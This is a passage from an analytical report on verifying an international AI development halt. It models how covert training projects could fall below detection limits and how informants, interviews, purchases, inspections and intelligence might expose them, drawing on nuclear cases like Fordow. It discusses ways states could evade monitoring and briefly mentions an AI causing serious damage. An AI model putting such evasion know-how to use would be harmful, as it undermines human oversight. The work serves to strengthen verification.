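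Yet after 4.2 years, the same covert project would reach the level at which the declared one started. Its lag would have grown from about 2.6 years to 4.2, so it would be falling further behind while becoming steadily more capable. Whether the agreement had failed would depend on whether the parties feared the declared project's starting level itself or only a rival that could keep up.

Measurements by Ho and colleagues suggest how quickly a project with fixed hardware would fall behind. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models have gained about 0.55 a year. They estimate that better methods and data alone contribute about 0.30 a year. A developer with all of those improvements but no additional compute would therefore fall about 0.25 further behind each year, nearly half a year's progress at the frontier.

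A covert project could narrow the gap by training on the outputs of declared models. Epoch AI guesses that this lets developers with little compute get close to the frontier's broad capabilities using several times less compute. That reduction would not repeat every year, and if it were fivefold, it would offset only 2.3 years of annual doubling in the declared project's compute. The leading companies could also withhold their best models. Catching up would take time each time, since Epoch AI points out that even a developer who instantly knew how to copy a new model might need three months to train its own, while the leaders moved further ahead.

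### When each kind of target applies

A fixed target suits dangers that better AI elsewhere would not remove. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biotechnology, where even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They also consider uncontrollable AI systems. Even if the leading developers recognised such a system and decided not to deploy it, the ability to build one would spread as the cost fell.

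The fixed compute requirement may also be small. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as GPT-3. Eight H100-equivalents could do that much computation in less than ten hours. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but a dangerous specialised model that needed only as much compute as AlphaFold would already be below every detection limit.

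A moving target makes sense where the gains go to whoever has the better system. Pilz and colleagues mention automated trading and litigation, where a slight lead can be worth a great deal, and some kinds of military competition may be similar. But the target can stop moving when performance nears a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives much of an advantage. In a field like this, a covert project could catch up however much compute the declared developers added.

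If declared developers add no compute and make no progress during a halt, the level a covert project has to match stays the same in every field, so the crossing formula applies to a race as well. Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause would probably work only while few developers had the relevant capability. Over a long pause, the access effect would let a growing number of developers reach it.

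Fixed targets pose their own difficulty because nobody knows in advance how much compute a dangerous capability will take. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as accuracy at predicting text, from capabilities, the real-world problems a model can solve. Performance improves smoothly with compute, but capabilities can appear abruptly. Without a halt, the largest developers would probably reach a dangerous capability first and could reveal roughly how much compute it took. Under a halt, the covert project might reach it first, so inspectors could have the wrong R and no way of finding out.

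### Inputs that depend on each other

The earlier tables combine every starting value with every rate, as if each combination were equally plausible, but certain starting values and rates tend to go together. A project that copies existing work can start with less compute than one that has to explore, and its compute needs will probably fall faster.

Averaging the projected dates for different kinds of project can give a date that fits none of them. With no new chips and a detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents, a copying project that needs 100,000 and cuts its compute requirement sixfold a year would fall below the limit in 1.3 years. An exploring project that needs 1,000,000 and cuts its requirement 1.3-fold a year would take 17.6 years.

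The terms of the agreement also affect several inputs at once. An agreement that stops chip production would end the covert project's gains in energy efficiency and might also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past algorithmic gain came from methods that save more compute in larger runs, so some of that gain would disappear if training runs stopped growing. A strict agreement might therefore mean no new chips and algorithmic progress at a rate of 1.3, while a loose one might allow new chips and a rate of 6. For a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, the crossing would come after 8.8 years under the strict agreement and 1.1 years under the loose one.

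Josephson and Tom Davidson disagree about how much a chip shortage would slow research. Josephson argues that hardware controls would hinder the discovery of the most valuable methods, but that smaller improvements would continue. Davidson objects that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though few runs are at frontier scale. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to show which methods are promising.

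That reply is not very reassuring about covert projects, because a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could run a hundred such experiments at once, each on 100 chips. Epoch AI also notes that AI capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A halt to chip production might therefore slow algorithmic progress less than the evidence on scale suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to future work to measure how much a ban on research would add.

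Automation could instead raise the rate of algorithmic progress. Scher and Thiergart point out that this progress comes largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may take over relatively early. A covert project with more hidden chips could run more of these systems, so a larger site might also progress faster. The formula omits this effect because a does not depend on the project's size.

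### Better detection

The formula also assumes that inspectors never get better at finding small sites. If the smallest site they can find shrinks by a factor of s each year, measured by its power, the crossing time becomes

ln(R / D) / ln(a × h / s).

If image analysis and sensors improved enough to halve the detectable size every two years, s would be about 1.4. With a at 3 and no new chips, a project would then need 3.0 years to close a tenfold gap instead of 2.1. If s were as high as 3, the gap would never close.

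Inspectors could not keep up that pace for long, because they would have to go from finding 10 MW sites to finding sites of less than 0.4 MW within three years. By 1 MW the cooling equipment already looks like a hotel's, so sharper pictures would add little. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether the present limits come from the methods people have proposed so far or from something more fundamental. They suggest research on new and combined methods, or on proving that no method could find sites below a certain size. (People who know about a site could expose one of any size, so this applies only to physical searches.)

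Detection seems more likely to improve in one large step than steadily. Finding 1 MW sites as reliably as 10 MW ones would delay the crossing by 2.1 years if a is 3, but by 8.8 years if a is 1.3. Better sensors would therefore delay it most under an agreement that had also slowed research. Concealment could improve too. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that methods for training over slow connections will let developers spread a given amount of compute across scattered hardware.

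### How fast GPT-4's level became cheaper

Past projections of this kind would mostly have been too slow. In MIRI's data, GPT-4 was the first model to score above 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, reaching 21.5 in March 2023. By July 2025, the training compute needed to score 20 had fallen roughly 150-fold, from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to around 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 8.6-fold a year.

A forecaster in 2023 would probably have expected a much smaller fall. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) put algorithmic progress in AI between 2012 and 2018 at 25-fold, about 1.7 times a year. That estimate came from image recognition, and the paper says it is unclear how well it represents AI in general. A later study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu, cited by Pilz and colleagues, found that the compute needed halved every nine months. The 2024 study of language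 models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put progress at 2.7 times a year. The table applies each rate to the 28 months after GPT-4's release, starting from the 1,700 H100s that could have trained GPT-4 in a year.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute | Fall over 28 months | H100s needed for a year at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | 1.7 times | 3.5-fold | 490 |
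| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5 times | 9-fold | 200 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7 times | 10-fold | 170 |
| MIRI's data for GPT-4's level | 8.6 times | 150-fold | 11 |

Even at 6.3 times a year, the top of the 2024 study's original interval, the fall would have been only about 74-fold. At the study's central rate, GPT-4's level of performance would have taken 2.3 years to become ten times cheaper, but it took a little over one.

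The measurement rests on eight record-setting models. Scher recalculated it leaving out one model at a time and got rates from 7.8 to 33 times a year, so no single model explains why it is so much higher than the earlier estimates. Uncertain compute figures are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which is about as capable as GPT-4, at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI estimated that figure from benchmark scores. Using such a model to test how much compute a score requires would be circular. When Scher kept only the models with the most reliable compute figures, the line began in July 2024 and fell 40-fold a year.

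The comparison also favours newer models, because it leaves out the extra computing some of them do for each answer. The earlier rates came from image recognition and text prediction, where progress may have been slower.

Checks against GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, give lower or less certain results. Epoch AI compared it with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took about as much compute to train but did much better on a general-knowledge test. The difference implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year. Pilz and colleagues report that two years after GPT-3's release, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a forum post, calculates that OpenAI could by then have matched GPT-3 with 170 times fewer operations.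 The post describes its estimates as very uncertain, and nobody had trained such a model to check them.

For a project that copies existing models, this history suggests that a rate of 3 may well be too low, which would make the crossing dates based on it too late. The history is much weaker evidence about a project trying to surpass existing models in isolation, because every developer in these comparisons could learn from others.

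These comparisons also cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that new methods for the later stages of training make it possible to match GPT-4.5 with about $20 million of pre-training, instead of the $200 million or so that OpenAI spent. But Epoch AI cautions that the total cost of developing a model may not have fallen, because experiments needed more compute than before. A covert project that could copy the new methods would get the tenfold saving, while one that had to discover them would also need enough hidden chips for the experiments.

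## What can reveal a project too small to see?

Even a small hidden site has people who know about it and someone who bought its chips. Inspectors and intelligence agencies can therefore look for its staff, messages and purchases as well as its buildings. Nobody has measured how likely these sources are to expose a covert AI project. The closest historical evidence comes from secret uranium enrichment plants, which became much easier to hide when centrifuges replaced an older technology.

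### Whistleblowers and informants

Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification. They think each could in principle verify compliance by itself, and that governments could start using them with little preparation. But they rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

A whistleblower can reveal where a site is, what it computes and who ordered it. An informant working for a foreign intelligence service can reveal the same things and keep reporting for years. According to Baker and colleagues, the success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. If each of n people independently has a chance q of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

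1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The table uses invented values of q.

| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

Cutting the staff to a tenth protects the secret about as well as making each person ten times less likely to talk. A government that replaced most of its researchers with AI systems would have fewer people who could talk, and it could also be more selective about the people it kept.

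The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had neither advantage. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and the FBI checked their backgrounds. Spies still passed on the design of the plutonium bomb and information about uranium enrichment. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds that most of the spies acted out of ideology, and that the project could not be selective about talent during a world war.

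MIRI wants to make covert projects employ more people. Its draft agreement required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, but a violator could have trained a model across thousands of smaller clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) proposed extending the rule to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model across unregistered clusters and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and the agreement would offer rewards and legal protection to anyone who reported the sites.

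MIRI's cost figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller experiments. Splitting 10,000 H100-equivalents into clusters of 16 would require 625 sites, and MIRI's argument about technicians is convincing for a network of that size. It does not apply to a project in one building, because a small resident staff might be able to look after all the chips in a single 10 MW facility.

### Interviews

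Inspectors could question AI researchers and engineers about their work and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues say the results depend on whether accomplices can lie without getting caught. Better lie detection might help, but governments could abuse it.

Interviews also get weaker as the staff shrinks, because inspectors have fewer accounts to compare. Fifty people give 1,225 pairs of accounts, while five give ten. A government could refuse to make its researchers available, but Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal as a violation in itself. People outside the project may also have useful information, for example that a former colleague has taken a job nobody will discuss.

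### Communications and missing researchers

Intercepted messages can reveal contact between a hidden site, its suppliers and the officials who oversee it. A small team at one site has less reason to communicate with outsiders than a large team spread over many sites, so this source weakens too. Breaking into a ministry's computers could still expose a small project if officials kept records of it.

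AI may help both the people looking for a covert project and the people hiding it. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and perhaps undermine the security of electronic communications. It also predicts so much disinformation and noise that human sources will matter more. But counterintelligence services might use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, which would make human sources harder to recruit and meet.

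Researchers can reveal a project by changing jobs or no longer publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the national security site War on the Rocks, lists hiring and publications among the clues analysts could combine with power use, satellite images and supply-chain data. Tracking researchers requires only a few prominent people to disappear from view, but it fails if the project relies on unknown researchers or AI systems. A ban on AI research would also weaken this method, because researchers who obeyed the ban would stop publishing too.

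### Purchases

A project's purchases depend on how much equipment it needs, not on how many people it employs. If a project replaced scientists with AI systems, its staff would reveal less about it, but it might have to buy more chips, which could make its purchases more revealing.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), intelligence agencies already search trade, financial and shipping data for illicit nuclear purchases. Much of this work followed the exposure of Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's network, which sold centrifuge technology abroad. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in Chinese records, which shows that similar methods can find even small purchases of AI hardware.

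But a government could buy its chips openly before an agreement began, when the order would look like any other. After that, it might need only occasional spare parts. To find the original purchase, investigators would need access to records from before the agreement.

### Inspections at short notice

An inspector inside a building can recognise a cluster of AI chips no matter how few people run it. MIRI's proposal would let the United States and China inspect sites they suspect or sites chosen at random.

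Random inspections would rarely find a small site. If a single site could plausibly be in any of a million buildings and inspectors visited 1,000 a year, they would have a 0.1% chance of finding it each year. Inspections are therefore mainly useful for checking tips from other sources. They have to happen soon after the tip, because a small cluster is easier to move than a large data centre.

Governments may not agree to enough inspections. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check could also spy. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

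### From gaseous diffusion to centrifuges

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Gaseous diffusion does this by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. Each barrier raises the share so little that a plant producing weapons-grade uranium needs thousands of stages. K-25, the diffusion plant the United States built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, occupied a building about half a mile long.

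A gas centrifuge spins the gas in a cylinder at high speed and enriches it far more at each stage than diffusion does. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit, while modern centrifuges take about 50. A plant that did 10,000 units of work a year would therefore draw about 2,900 kilowatts with diffusion but 57 kilowatts with centrifuges, which is about as much as 57 H100s draw.

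That is a fiftyfold reduction in power. AI chips that became 1.4 times as efficient each year would take nearly 12 years to match it, while algorithms that cut the required compute threefold each year would take about three and a half.

### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

Iran built two centrifuge plants in secret. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, publicly revealed the one near Natanz. Builders had started work there about a year earlier on underground halls meant for roughly 50,000 centrifuges. Analysts disagree about where the group got its information and how much Western intelligence agencies already knew. Because Natanz was a large construction project, its exposure is weak evidence about whether anyone would have noticed a small plant.

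Fordow is a better test. Iran designed this plant, inside a mountain near Qom, for about 3,000 centrifuges. The American, French and British leaders revealed it in September 2009, days after Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was building another enrichment plant. US officials said that intelligence agencies had been watching the site for years. Iran said construction began in 2007, but the IAEA said satellite images showed building work there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Work had therefore been under way for two to seven years when the plant was revealed.

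Neither plant had begun enriching uranium when it became public, so other governments still had time to respond. But Iran had started its centrifuge programme in 1985, about 17 years before the Natanz announcement, and had spent much of that time working in places far smaller than either plant. AI research on a few chips could likewise continue for years before a project needed a site large enough to attract attention.

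### The plants nobody found

These cases can't show how often secret plants escape detection, because plants that were never found aren't in the record. Allison and Herzog count four substantial secret nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. The detection rate would be 100% if those were the only ones, but 50% if four others were never found.

Even the known cases include serious failures of detection. Allison and Herzog note that regular IAEA inspections largely missed Iraq's extensive nuclear programme until 1991. Governments responded by negotiating broader inspection rights. Detection has often improved this way, in bursts after a failure.

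The selection problem also affects Allison and Herzog's model of future proliferation. They assume that states begin 0.05 secret nuclear efforts a year. They compare this with the rate of discoveries, which they put at 0.06 a year after leaving out two programmes that began before 1991. The rate of discoveries is close to the rate of attempts only if nearly every attempt is discovered. If half stayed hidden, the true rate of attempts would be about 0.12 a year.

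Their model also assumes that the chance of detection never falls below 10%, however good concealment becomes. They report that raising this minimum to 15% would halve the expected number of undetected efforts in the scenarios with the fastest AI progress. But their published formula gives a reduction of only about 6%, because the expected number is proportional to one minus the minimum, which would fall from 0.90 to 0.85.

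*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) finds that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those governments have managed in nuclear arms control. But it focuses on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, so it offers less reassurance about a project that needs far fewer.

### Chips and uranium

Almost all advanced AI chips come from a few factories. In this important respect, they are easier to control than centrifuges, which several countries, including Iran, have learned to build.

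In other ways, AI chips are harder to monitor than uranium enrichment. Enrichment can leave particles that inspectors collect by wiping surfaces, but a computation leaves no such residue on a chip. Hundreds of millions of people use services that run on AI chips, so owning the chips is not suspicious, while a hall full of uranium centrifuges has few innocent explanations. A stolen or hidden AI model can be copied to many computers within hours, whereas a state has to enrich more uranium for every additional bomb.

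The amount of enrichment needed for a bomb also stays roughly constant. Intelligence agencies had decades to learn what a centrifuge plant looked like and what its builders had to buy. With AI, the smallest site worth finding may shrink every year, so what agencies learn from one generation of covert projects might be of little use in finding the next.

### Detection over several years

Even a modest yearly chance of detection adds up. If a project has a chance p of being exposed each year and the years are independent, its chance of exposure within n years is

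1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of exposure is 20% each year and the years are independent, the chance over four years is 59%. But the years may not be independent, because a site that survives its first year may have an especially good hiding place or especially loyal staff, which will protect it in later years too. Suppose half of all covert projects are impossible to find and the other half each have a 40% chance of exposure every year. The average chance in the first year is still 20%, but the cumulative chance then rises more slowly.

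| Time | Independent years | Half of projects impossible to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 20% |
| 2 years | 36% | 32% |
| 4 years | 59% | 44% |
| 10 years | 89% | 50% |

In the second case, waiting longer would never raise the chance above 50%. The same problem arises when inspectors combine sources. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent, but a project with 20 loyal people in one building could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and intercepts at once.

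The time available to expose a covert project depends on how fast algorithms improve. In the earlier calculations, a project that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year, but had only 10,000, would finish in 2.3 years if the compute required fell threefold a year and in 4.9 years if it fell 1.3-fold. If the chance of exposure were 20% each year, independent of other years, the chance of exposing the project before it finished would be 40% in the faster case and 66% in the slower one. An agreement that slowed research would therefore also give informants and investigators more time.

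Exposure also has to come early enough for governments to act. Daley points out that if inspectors detect a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, the discovery is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning.

### The disagreement over Plan A

In the online discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, one commenter put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, assuming governments had dismantled the AI chip industry. The commenter expected governments to bomb any project they found, and thought fear of both AI and discovery would deter the United States and China from trying. Another commenter objected that each country would still have a reason to cheat, because it could gain power by secretly building a stronger AI than its rival.

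The 70% figure is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. If each year's outcome is independent of the others, intelligence agencies would need about a 21% chance of success per year to reach 70% over five years, or about 11% per year over ten. Both rates seem possible for a project with hundreds of staff, but harder to believe for one with 20.

The commenter also expected a successful project to be exposed once it used its AI. If the AI had to build robots, factories and weapons before it could do much harm, other governments would probably notice, especially in a world with little advanced computing or robotics. Under Plan A, this activity would stand out less among the many robots and data centres already operating. This kind of detection doesn't depend on the size of the hidden site, but it comes only after the AI exists. It would fail against an AI that could do serious damage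 without first building up industry.

The scenario's developers at the AI Futures Project are less sure. One member, discussing the same proposal, did not think the outcome of a contest with a covert project was obvious. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says that further work could significantly improve its analysis and identify more ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects.

### National intelligence and the price of more access

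In 2026 the Washington think tank IFP recommended that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute abroad. The agencies would draw on informants, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and chip records, much as they track nuclear material to support the IAEA's investigations. IFP argues that governments may need an agreement before the technology for verifying it is ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the verification. By its account, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical methods of AI verification.

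The recommendation concerns "large quantities of compute", and IFP does not estimate the smallest project that agencies could find. Intelligence is also hard for third parties to verify, Baker and colleagues note, so a government might be convinced that a rival was cheating but unable to persuade anyone else without exposing its source.

Intelligence agencies are also better at finding activity than at explaining it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say they think unilateral methods, which work without the other state's cooperation, can show broadly what a state is doing, such as investing in chips and power, but can't reliably show what its computers are running. In their view, a few years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable if states help to demonstrate their own compliance. A government would not give this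 help at a site whose existence it denied, so inspectors would have to find the site first.

Cooperation carries its own risk, because access that gives one government more assurance may expose another's secrets. Records meant to show that a data centre is complying might also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its chips, or which buildings support its military. Daley describes a loop in which governments restrict access for fear of spying, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI analysis could make the loop worse by extracting more secrets from the same records.

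Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected government check what inspectors collected and kept. Daley says it is conjecture whether this would work against a determined state. These safeguards also can't limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources, so the monitoring that IFP recommends would still cause suspicion even if every inspection collected only evidence of compliance.

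Daley also proposes joint tests of what monitoring systems can detect, what they leak and how quickly they give warning. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out ways to verify a ban on all nuclear tests before governments agreed to one in 1996. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so Daley suggests short cycles of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises. Exercises in which one team runs a small hidden site and another searches for it could produce the first measured detection rates, to replace the invented ones used here.
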